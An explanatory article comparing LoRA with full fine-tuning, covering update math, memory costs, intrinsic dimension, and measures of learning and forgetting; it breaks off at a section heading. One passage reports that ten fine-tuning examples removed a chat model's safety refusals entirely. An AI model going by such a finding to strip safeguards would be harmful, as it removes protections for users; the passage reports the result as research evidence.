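# Low-rank adaptation versus full fine-tuning: how much a language model learns and forgets

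## How LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its developers first pretrain it on a very large, general body of text, which sets the values of its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in the network. They or their customers then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA*, and Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, describe it as the standard approach for fine-tuning large models.

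When LoRA and full fine-tuning bring a model to the same score on a task, that score doesn't measure what happened to the model's other abilities. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) asked whether two such models are the same, and found that models with equal accuracy could differ markedly in their weights. Whether the scores match at all can depend on the learning rate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small models to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. Full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 percentage points at conventional settings, but on one of the two architectures the lead vanished when they chose each method's learning rate with the same search procedure.

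### Weights, gradients and the learning rate

Most of a language model's weights are stored in rectangular grids of numbers called weight matrices. A layer receives a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix W to produce a new list, Wx. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with the weights taken from one row of W. In a model with seven billion weights, a typical matrix has 4096 rows and 4096 columns.

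Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is higher when the model's predictions fit the training data worse. The gradient G contains, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A gradient step moves each weight against its gradient, changing the weights W to W − ηG, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. If a weight has a gradient of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step lowers that weight by 0.005. Training repeats this thousands of times on fresh batches of data. In practice, most people use a refinement such as Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to rescale its steps. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, picture the loss as a landscape of hills and valleys with one dimension per weight.

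### The two updates

Write W₀ for a pretrained matrix. After full fine-tuning the matrix is

W = W₀ + ΔW,

where ΔW is whatever the gradient steps add up to. Nothing restricts it, and each of its entries can take any value. After LoRA the matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here W₀ stays frozen, and training changes only B and A, which make up the adapter for that matrix. B is tall and thin, with r columns, and A is short and wide, with r rows. The rank r is a small whole number that the engineer picks in advance, and α is a constant scaling factor. An input passes through the frozen matrix as before. It also passes through A, which reduces 4096 numbers to r numbers, and then through B, which expands them back to 4096. The layer adds the two results, so LoRA can change the layer's output only through those r numbers.

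With r = 16, A and B each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers in total. Full fine-tuning of the same matrix trains all 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216. LoRA therefore trains 0.78% as many numbers.

Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. The gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG, where the raised T means that rows and columns are swapped. While B is zero, the gradient for A is also zero, so only B changes. If both started at zero, neither would ever change. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the adapter as a gradient compressor: early in training, LoRA follows only the part of the full fine-tuning gradient that lies along the r input directions set by the random A. As B grows, changes to A also begin to affect the model,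 and Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) points out that the effective learning rate therefore rises over the course of a run.

Dividing by r keeps different ranks comparable. BA is a sum of r simple pieces, each with the same expected first update, so dividing by r gives an average whose expected size does not depend on r. But researchers choose α in different ways. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, fixed α at 32 for every rank, while Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, set α to twice the rank. Both conventions multiply BA by 2 at rank 16, but at rank 256 the first multiplies it by 0.125 and the second still by 2. Two experiments described as "LoRA at rank 256" can therefore differ sixteenfold in this multiplier, which trades off directly against the learning rate.

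### Rank and singular values

A 3×3 matrix with 5, 2 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere multiplies the first number of its input by 5, the second by 2 and the third by 0. Its outputs form a plane, which has two independent directions, so the matrix has rank 2.

Most matrices do not line up so neatly with the axes, but every matrix behaves this way once one finds the right axes for it. Singular value decomposition is the procedure that finds them. It produces a set of perpendicular input directions and a matching set of perpendicular output directions, the singular vectors, together with a strength for each pair, the singular value. The matrix sends each input direction to its partner and stretches it by the singular value. In symbols,

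W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where v is an input direction, u an output direction and σ the strength, from the largest down. In the small example the directions are the ordinary axes and the singular values are 5, 2 and 0. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero.

Replacing the 0 with 0.01 raises the rank to 3, even though the matrix does almost exactly what it did before. Researchers therefore also use measures of effective rank, which account for how unevenly the strength is spread.

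The product BA has rank at most r. If the ideal change to a matrix were a diagonal matrix with entries 5, 2 and 0, a rank-1 adapter could at best reproduce the 5 and would lose the 2. More generally, Albert, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RandLoRA* that a rank-r adapter can approximate an update no better than the update's r components with the largest singular values. This limits only the number of directions in the change. The singular values in those directions can be any size, so a low-rank change can still be large.

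The change LoRA makes to the weights is often small in practice. In one reinforcement-learning comparison, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did, though this is a measurement from that run and could have come out differently. LoRA also left the embedding layer (which turns text into numbers) and the output layer exactly as they were, which was certain in advance because neither had an adapter.

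### Memory, merging and many adapters

LoRA is popular mainly because it reduces the memory needed for training. Full fine-tuning with Adam stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight, often at higher precision than the weights themselves. A common rule of thumb, which Li, Zhang and Giannakis repeat, is 16 gigabytes per billion weights, or about 128 gigabytes for a model with eight billion. LoRA freezes the original weights, so they need none of this extra storage. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The frozen model must stay in memory and takes up about 350 gigabytes, so little further reduction is possible.

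Sources disagree about whether LoRA reduces the computation needed for training. Thinking Machines Lab counts the operations for a square matrix of width N. Full fine-tuning needs about N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to find the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips the last of these and adds 6Nr for an adapter of rank r, which brings the total to 67% of that for full fine-tuning when N = 4096 and r = 16. By contrast, He and colleagues write that LoRA adds operations in training, most noticeably on a single processor. Thinking Machines Lab's count seems right for the large matrix products, and Hu and colleagues measured faster training on GPT-3, at 43.1 tokens (word pieces) per second per processor against 32.5 for full fine-tuning.

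After training, an engineer can merge the adapter into the model by computing W₀ + (α/r)BA once, storing the sum, and discarding B and A. The merged model has the same shape and speed as the original. Subtracting (α/r)BA undoes the merge. This update has rank at most r, but the merged matrix usually has a higher rank because pretrained matrices typically have full rank. Researchers can therefore apply singular value decomposition to both a merged LoRA matrix and a fully fine-tuned one, and compare their singular vectors with those of W₀.

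Merging is the wrong choice for a company that serves many customized models at once, because each merged model is another full copy. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the adapters separate. It runs the large multiplication by the shared base weights for a whole batch of requests together, then adds the small product from each request's adapter. It stores the adapters in main memory and fetches only those used by the current batch, so it can serve thousands of them from a single graphics processor. Separate adapters also take less storage. Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take about 354 gigabytes as one base model with a hundred adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies.

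### Three kinds of further training

LoRA and full fine-tuning are both ways of changing a model's weights, and either can be used with any training objective. Much of the conflicting evidence about them comes from experiments that used different objectives.

In continued pretraining, a model keeps training on next-token prediction, using a large amount of raw text from a new domain. Biderman and colleagues, for instance, used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages.

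Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with answers, raising the probability it assigns to each token of the answer. The datasets are much smaller than those used for pretraining. Biderman and colleagues, who call this method instruction finetuning, used 73 million tokens of programming questions and 103 million of mathematics.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating given ones. A program checks whether each answer is correct, and the algorithm makes the correct ones more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which used this check in place of the learned reward model of earlier reinforcement learning on language models.

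### Why a low-rank update might be enough

Hu and colleagues based LoRA on the hypothesis that the weight changes needed to adapt a model have a low "intrinsic rank". They drew this hypothesis from earlier work on how many values training has to set correctly.

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues begin that work with a toy problem that has 1000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. The parameters have to meet only ten conditions, so the problem has an intrinsic dimension of 10. Nobody can count the conditions this way for a real network, so the researchers estimate its intrinsic dimension by training it. They freeze the starting weights, pick a random subspace with d dimensions, and let training move only within it. They raise d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. A network for reading handwritten digits, with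 199,210 weights, needed about 750 dimensions.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, needed only 207 trained numbers to reach 90% of full fine-tuning's performance at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Larger models tended to need fewer, and harder tasks needed more.

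These figures depend on the 90% threshold. When Li, Farkhoor and colleagues required performance indistinguishable from ordinary training, the measured dimension varied widely and could come close to the full number of weights. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the estimate depends on the chosen tolerance and the optimizer, so it is not a fixed property of the task.

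A change described by few numbers need not be low-rank. One built from 207 numbers by random projection will generally be full-rank in every matrix. Albert and colleagues use this fact in a method that learns only scaling coefficients for a set of fixed random matrices, which produces full-rank updates with no more trained numbers than LoRA. On CLIP, a model that links images and text, their method closed a gap to full fine-tuning that raising LoRA's rank could not close. The intrinsic-dimension results therefore made low-rank updates reasonable to try, but did not show that the useful updates are low-rank.

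A low rank was enough on the tasks Hu and colleagues tried. On GPT-3, with adapters on two of the attention matrices, rank 1 scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries and rank 64 scored 73.5%. They did not expect this to hold for every task. If the task were in a different language from the pretraining data, for example, retraining the whole model could well do better. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, which raised a seven-billion-weight model's score on grade-school mathematics from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Some of the gain may come from answer format, since the same model scores 88% before this training in another of their set-ups, but the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training is hard to explain by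 format alone.

The hypothesis is only that a good low-rank update exists. Full fine-tuning isn't constrained to find it, and Biderman and colleagues found that its updates had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

Three claims about the effects of this difference are in dispute. Biderman and colleagues claim that a model trained with LoRA learns less of a new domain than one trained with full fine-tuning, but also forgets less of what it could do before. Shuttleworth and colleagues claim that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, introduces strong singular vectors into the weights that resemble none in the pretrained matrix, which they call intruder dimensions. Thinking Machines Lab claims that LoRA, if properly configured, matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1.

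## What counts as learning, forgetting and drift

Testing whether LoRA "learns less and forgets less" requires measures of learning and forgetting, and a rule for choosing which LoRA and fully fine-tuned models to compare. Research groups have made different choices, which explains some of their disagreements.

Learning is the easier of the two to measure. Biderman and colleagues use the benchmarks HumanEval and GSM8K. In HumanEval, the model writes Python functions for 164 short problems, and each function must pass all of its unit tests. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, with 1,319 in the test set. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) train the small model GPT-2 and instead measure its loss on held-out examples from the new task. Loss reflects improvements too small to turn a wrong answer into a right one. A benchmark score is closer to what users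 care about, but it can rise just because the model has learned the expected answer format.

Forgetting is harder to define than learning because a model can drift from its starting point in its weights, outputs or abilities, and a large change in one can accompany a small change in another.

### Drift in the weights

The usual measure of weight drift is the Frobenius norm of ΔW, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so an update with singular values 3 and 4 has norm 5. Researchers often divide this norm by that of the original matrix W₀ to get the relative change.

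A lower-rank update can have a larger norm than a higher-rank one. For example, a rank-one update with singular value 10 has a Frobenius norm of 10, while a full-rank update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix whose singular values are all 0.01 has a norm of 0.64. By this measure, the rank-one update causes about 16 times as much drift.

The norm of an update also doesn't reflect its direction. A rank-one update σuvᵀ changes a layer's output only for inputs with a component along v. Even a huge σ doesn't change the model's behavior on ordinary prompts if the inputs they produce at that layer are perpendicular to v, but the same update affects nearly all prompts if nearly all inputs have a component along v.

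Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show that forgetting can depend heavily on the direction of the weight update. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, on documents stating new facts, and its recall of facts it already knew fell sharply. They then subtracted the component with the largest singular value from the update to each weight matrix, which restored most of the lost recall. Subtracting a random rank-one matrix of the same norm made no difference.

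Comparing singular values before and after training can also hide how much a model has changed, because most small updates leave them almost the same. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, found that when LoRA adapted Llama-3.1-8B, the change in the singular values was only 3 to 4% as large as the change in the weights. They also prove that for a small update in a random direction to a matrix of width 4096, this ratio is typically 1/√4096, or about 1.6%. Nearly all of the change in Llama was in the singular vectors. When they restored the pretrained singular values and kept the new vectors, task performance stayed within about one percentage point.

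### Drift in the outputs

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of next-token probabilities, q, lies from another, p:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

where the sum runs over all tokens x. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and that fine-tuning moves their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. Then

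KL(old, new) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Swapping the two distributions gives KL(new, old) ≈ 0.31 nats, so a reported KL is hard to interpret without knowing which distribution comes first. If the new model gave the second token a probability of zero, KL(old, new) would be infinite, while KL(new, old) would be only 0.11 nats. KL(old, new) is large when the new model gives almost no probability to something the old one would have written. KL(new, old) is large when the new model often writes things the old one would almost never have written. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, call KL(old, new) forward KL and KL(new, old) reverse KL.

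Answer length also matters, because the divergence between two models' complete answers is the sum of their token-by-token divergences, averaged over answers drawn from the first model. At 0.23 nats per token, the divergence over a 100-token answer is 23 nats, so per-token and per-answer figures are not comparable.

The choice of prompts matters most. Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on prompts from the new task and propose it as a predictor of forgetting. This is practical because new-task prompts are always available, whereas nobody can list everything a large model could do before. But a model could learn to answer mathematics questions in a completely new style and still answer everything else exactly as before. Its KL on mathematics prompts would be large, although it would have forgotten nothing outside mathematics. KL on the new task therefore measures drift, and experiments have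 to establish whether it tracks forgetting.

### Drift in abilities

The most direct way to look for forgetting is to test the model on things it could do before fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues average its scores on three benchmarks that many other studies also use. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description of an everyday event. In WinoGrande, it uses common sense to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice grade-school science questions.

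For all three benchmarks, the evaluation program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, rather than having it write an answer. An item counts as correct if the right option ranks highest. Guessing would score about 25% on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge and 50% on WinoGrande, so a model that had forgotten everything would still average about 33%.

An average score can also hide changes that cancel out. A model that forgets one in ten answers and gains the same number of others keeps the same score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore separately count the items that go from right to wrong and those that go from wrong to right.

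Guessing inflates these counts. If a model can answer 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, 7.5% of the items will go from right to wrong between two tests by luck alone (40% × ¼ × ¾). Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of such flips, but their formula would remove only 3 of these 7.5 points. It multiplies the share of lucky guesses before training by the overall error rate afterward (10% × 30%), although the error rate is likely to be higher on questions the model could not answer before.

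The main alternative to benchmarks is to measure the model's loss on general text like its pretraining data. Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 themselves on a collection called OpenWebText, so they could measure forgetting on held-out text from the same source. Li, Lu and Liu used models that other organizations had pretrained, and substituted Wikipedia text for the pretraining data.

Loss can differ between models whose task scores are nearly the same. In one comparison, Llama models trained on code scored 54.8% on a programming benchmark with LoRA and 54.4% with orthogonal fine-tuning, a method that rotates the pretrained matrices instead of adding to them. Their loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.011 nats per token with LoRA and by 0.025 with orthogonal fine-tuning. The weakness of loss as a measure is that it is difficult to say which skills, if any, a rise of 0.025 nats puts at risk.

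Loss on general text is also closely related to output drift. If the old model had generated the text, the average rise in loss would equal KL(old, new) on that text. Human-written text is not quite what the old model would have produced, so in practice the rise in loss differs from the KL.

### When the measures disagree

Changing very few weights can severely damage a model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set two of OLMo-7B's seven billion weights to zero. The model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on Wikipedia text rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,000. But accuracy on ARC-Easy, an easier relative of ARC-Challenge, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, still well above the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

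The same treatment lowered the smaller OLMo-1B's multiple-choice score to 27.0%, close to guessing, so these scores do not always survive such damage. Not every large weight is critical, however. In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights of the relevant kind had no measurable effect. Deleting a chosen weight also differs from training, which changes many weights slightly. Still, the experiment shows that a small change in the weights does not guarantee a small change in behavior. In fine-tuning runs, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found that the size of the weight change did not predict severe forgetting (*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*).

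A model might also keep its multiple-choice scores and lose the ability to write working code. It can pass a multiple-choice item by ranking one option above a few others, but to write a program it has to produce a long run of tokens with no fatal error. If each token of a 200-token program is acceptable with probability 0.999, the whole program succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 13% at 0.99. Such a small drop in the quality of each token could easily leave the ranking of four answer options unchanged.

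Such a model has forgotten how to do something it could do before, but HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge would not detect the loss. In Joshi and colleagues' runs, most of the decline came in tests where the model has to write its answer. A study that relies on these three multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore understate forgetting for both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### Lost knowledge or trouble producing the answer

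When a model's score falls, it may still have the knowledge being tested. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialized for code that, when asked who was the president of the US, would reply and then continue into code, often with the answer embedded in it. This made the answer hard for the grading program to find. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem, which would not have happened if the models had lost the fact.

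In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They next briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, which it could answer only if it still held the facts. It scored nearly 100% when they did this at step 150, and 96% when they did it at the end of the new training.

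Their safety experiment is weaker evidence. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it obey any request took its rate of safe responses from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. This could mean that the original safety training had survived, or that ten examples were enough to teach refusing afresh, since it is one simple behavior. The second explanation would not work for thousands of birthdays, because ten examples could not have taught the model that many facts.

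Palit and colleagues found that recall can partly recover without retraining on the old facts. In a model trained on similar biographies, recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly returned as training on only new facts continued, and then slowly declined. They attribute the collapse to the new facts initially shifting the model's internal states for all the old facts in the same direction, toward the new answers, which blocks recall without destroying the stored facts. They attribute the slow decline to smaller changes that differ for each fact and build up over time. A slow decline also remained in OLMo 2 1B after they subtracted the strongest component of each update, and this remaining decline looks like real loss of knowledge.

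A user gets the same wrong answer whether the model has lost a fact or still stores it but fails to produce it, so it is reasonable to count both as forgetting. However, a better prompt or brief retraining may restore an ability the model still has, while an erased one has to be taught again. If a fully fine-tuned model scores lower than a LoRA model on an old task, the score alone doesn't show whether it has lost more knowledge or only drifted further from the expected answer format.

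### Three ways to compare two methods

LoRA and full fine-tuning each produce a different model for every combination of learning rate and training length, so comparing the two methods requires choosing which of these models to compare.

One option is to compare the methods at the settings where each learns best. Biderman and colleagues did this by searching over learning rates for each method and using the best one. This suits an engineer who will tune only for the target task. But if one model has learned more than the other, the extra learning may be the reason it forgot more.

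Another approach is to compare models that have learned equally well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) compare models trained with different learning rates at the same fine-tuning loss. This removes the difference in learning, at least as measured by loss. For LoRA and full fine-tuning, the approach works only over the range that both can reach, so it can't compare them at scores that only full fine-tuning attains.

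The most complete comparison uses each method's whole learning-forgetting frontier. One checkpoint beats another if it is at least as good on both learning and forgetting and better on at least one. A method's frontier is the set of its checkpoints that none of its other checkpoints beat. Liu and colleagues build their frontiers from every run in a search over learning rates, including checkpoints saved partway through each run.

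An invented example shows how the choice can reverse a conclusion:

| Model | Target-task score | Points lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 65 | 8 |
| Full fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 61 | 1 |

When each method uses the setting that learns most, LoRA (60, 2) learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning (65, 8). At roughly equal target scores, LoRA (60, 2) forgets more than full fine-tuning (61, 1). Full fine-tuning's frontier includes both of its models, because neither beats the other on both learning and forgetting, and the model at (61, 1) beats LoRA on both. The claim that LoRA forgets less is therefore true of the best-learning models but false of the methods' frontiers.

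Which method wins a frontier comparison can depend on which settings the researchers tried. If someone had also tried LoRA at a lower learning rate and obtained (61, 0.5), LoRA would win at that score. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) varies the learning rate to draw the frontier for full fine-tuning, but varies the rank, the scaling factor and the choice of adapted matrices for LoRA. A gap between the two frontiers could come partly from this difference. A method with more runs also has an advantage, because a frontier keeps only the best points, including lucky ones. Joshi and colleagues guard against this on most of their tests by choosing settings on one set of questions and reporting scores on another.

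Careful comparisons of LoRA-like methods are rare. Li, Lu and Liu reviewed 64 papers that introduced such a method and compared it with another. Only seven clearly documented that they chose each method's learning rate from at least three candidates using separate validation data, and only nine documented that they trained both methods more than once to see how much the results varied.

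## What LoRA fails to learn in supervised training

The claim that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning goes back to Biderman and colleagues, who tested both methods on Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2023. Several earlier comparisons had found LoRA about as good as full fine-tuning, but many of them used small models and tasks that are easy for modern models, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence. Biderman and colleagues chose programming and mathematics, where Llama-2-7B had a lot to learn. Before further training, it solved only 14.5% of the GSM8K problems.

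### Code and mathematics on Llama-2-7B

In each domain they ran both continued pretraining, on up to 20 billion tokens, and supervised fine-tuning, on about 100 million tokens that the model went through up to 16 times. For every condition they trained one model with full fine-tuning and three with LoRA, at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and they put adapters on all the weight matrices inside the model's layers. At equal training lengths, the models solved these fractions of the test problems:

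| Training | Test | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematical web pages, 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 0.158 | 0.163 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Programming questions, 4 passes | HumanEval | 0.358 | 0.417 | 0.498 | 0.470 |
| Mathematics questions, 4 passes | GSM8K | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.625 | 0.642 |

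In continued pretraining, full fine-tuning outperformed LoRA at every LoRA rank, and its lead grew with more data. On code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to score 0.224, while full fine-tuning scored 0.218 after 4 billion. In mathematics, LoRA's best score was 0.203, after 16 billion tokens, and another 4 billion did not raise it. Full fine-tuning reached 0.293 and was still improving.

In supervised fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 256 did about as well as full fine-tuning. At each method's best training length, LoRA scored 0.498 on code against 0.497 for full fine-tuning, and 0.634 in mathematics against 0.642. In mathematics, LoRA needed eight passes through the data to reach its score, while full fine-tuning reached 0.641 in two. Rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning in mathematics but not on code. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because mathematics problems in English are closer to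 the model's pretraining data.

When the training data was Tülu-v2-mix, a broader collection of about 326,000 conversations and exercises, LoRA's best GSM8K score was 0.335 and full fine-tuning's was 0.324. Even at rank 16, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, although the chat test had only 80 questions.

The mathematics result is stronger evidence than the code result for a gap in continued pretraining. The difference of 0.039 on HumanEval is only about six problems, and Biderman and colleagues trained only one model per condition. The difference of 0.09 on GSM8K is about 119 problems, more than five times the standard error. Still, full fine-tuning led on code at all eight training lengths they tested, which would be unlikely by chance.

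The learning rates are a more serious concern. Biderman and colleagues present learning-rate searches only for the supervised datasets, where LoRA's best rate was 10 times that of full fine-tuning on code and 20 times on mathematics. For continued pretraining on code, they list the same rate, 0.00001, for both methods, so LoRA may have learned less partly because its steps were too small. For continued pretraining on mathematics, they gave LoRA four times the rate of full fine-tuning, yet the gap between the methods was larger than on code. The learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

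### Does a high-rank update need a high-rank adapter?

Biderman and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because full fine-tuning makes changes of much higher rank than LoRA can. In one attention matrix of width 4096, it took more than 1,500 singular values of full fine-tuning's update ΔW to account for 90% of its squared Frobenius norm. The count was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank after 0.25 billion tokens of code, and it rose with further training.

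This count is a poor measure of how many directions the task requires, because random noise has a very high rank. Suppose that the useful part of an update is a single direction with singular value 10, and that training also adds noise of typical size 0.005 to every entry of a 4096 × 4096 matrix. The largest singular value of the noise is about 0.64, so the useful direction is more than 15 times as strong as any noise direction. But the thousands of noise directions together make up four fifths of the update's squared norm. Reaching 90% of the squared norm would take about 1,900 singular values, even though a rank-1 adapter could supply everything useful.

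Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that a good low-rank solution may exist even if full fine-tuning does not usually find it. They also show that adding a little random noise to a matrix gives it singular values similar to those seen after full fine-tuning. They measured the rank of the updates only for continued pretraining on code, so the rank in supervised fine-tuning, where LoRA did well, is unknown.

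The scores in the table are better evidence that rank matters, since they mostly rise with it. However, a higher rank gives an adapter both more directions and more parameters, so LoRA could fall behind either because the right change to the weights doesn't fit into a few directions or because a small adapter can't store enough information.

### Loss curves at different ranks

Thinking Machines Lab argues for the second explanation. Its researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two supervised datasets, Tulu3 for following instructions and OpenThoughts3 for reasoning. They varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. They measured loss instead of benchmark scores because loss gives smoother curves and doesn't depend on a particular test.

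For each rank, the researchers plotted the lowest loss that any learning rate gave at each step. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same line, with the loss falling in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank adapters followed that line at first, but then their loss began to fall more slowly, and this happened sooner at lower ranks. On a model with one billion weights, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which they think may be random variation.

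The rank-4 adapter kept up until it had seen a certain amount of data, as one would expect if it were running out of capacity. A shortage of directions would not obviously produce this pattern, because if the task needed 100 directions from the start, the adapter should lag early on. The curves are not conclusive, however, because the first things a model learns may need fewer directions than later ones.

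Baseten (2025), a company that trains and serves AI models, found the same pattern when it used datasets of different sizes to fine-tune a model to write clinical notes. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning at every dataset size, while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples.

### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines Lab uses this idea to estimate how large a dataset an adapter can hold. Earlier work on memorization found that a neural network can store about 2 bits per parameter. The total loss over a first pass through a dataset is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to memorize it. A language model's loss on typical training text is about 1 bit (0.69 nats) per token, so an adapter with P parameters should have room for a dataset of about 2P tokens.

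For Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter on all layers has about 2.7 million parameters per unit of rank. A dataset of 100 million tokens contains about 100 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing it would take 50 million parameters, or a rank of about 19, so rank 16 would be slightly too small and rank 32 more than enough. The 20 billion tokens that Biderman and colleagues used would take 10 billion parameters, more than the whole model has. At rank 256, the adapter has 0.7 billion parameters and could store about 1.4 billion bits, or 7% of such a dataset.

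Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, directly tested the figure of 2 bits per parameter. They trained adapters to memorize sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Without memorization, encoding such a sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits, because random tokens have no pattern to exploit. If the trained model can encode it in 300 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 404. On a tiny model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models, the larger with 1.5 billion weights, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter and were still improving when training stopped. The 2-bit estimate therefore seems reasonable, perhaps a little low, though these experiments didn't include a model of the size that companies usually fine-tune.

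The figure of 1 bit per token is less certain, since a model can learn from its training data without memorizing it. Thousands of worked solutions may illustrate the same few methods, and an adapter that stored only the methods would need far less space. Thinking Machines Lab therefore expects its calculation to overstate the capacity that useful learning requires. The full fine-tuning experiments of Biderman and colleagues also show that a model can learn without memorizing all its data. At 2 bits per weight, Llama-2-7B could not have memorized 20 billion tokens either, but its scores kept rising.

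The estimate fits some results on real data but not others. Baseten's clinical examples had about 1,000 output tokens each, so 30,000 of them contain about 30 million bits. If Baseten's model was about the size of Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate would put the limit between rank 5 and rank 6, which would fit the failure at rank 4 and the success at rank 8.

But the estimate fails on the programming questions that Biderman and colleagues used. That dataset has 73 million tokens, and a rank-16 adapter on a model with seven billion weights has about 40 million parameters, enough to store about 80 million bits. By the estimate, rank 16 should have been sufficient, but after four passes through the data it scored 0.358, while rank 256 scored 0.498.

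Training time may explain part of this failure. Tan and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of steps to fill their adapters, and after 16,000 steps the adapters on the tiny model held 14 to 34% less than at the end. Four passes through the programming questions took no more than about 2,300 steps. An adapter with enough room for a dataset may not have had time to use it, and the estimate doesn't account for speed. It is safer to use a larger adapter than the estimate requires. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* cites a rule from Thinking Machines Lab's documentation that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as the training data has answer tokens, which is twice the estimated minimum.

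### Which layers get an adapter

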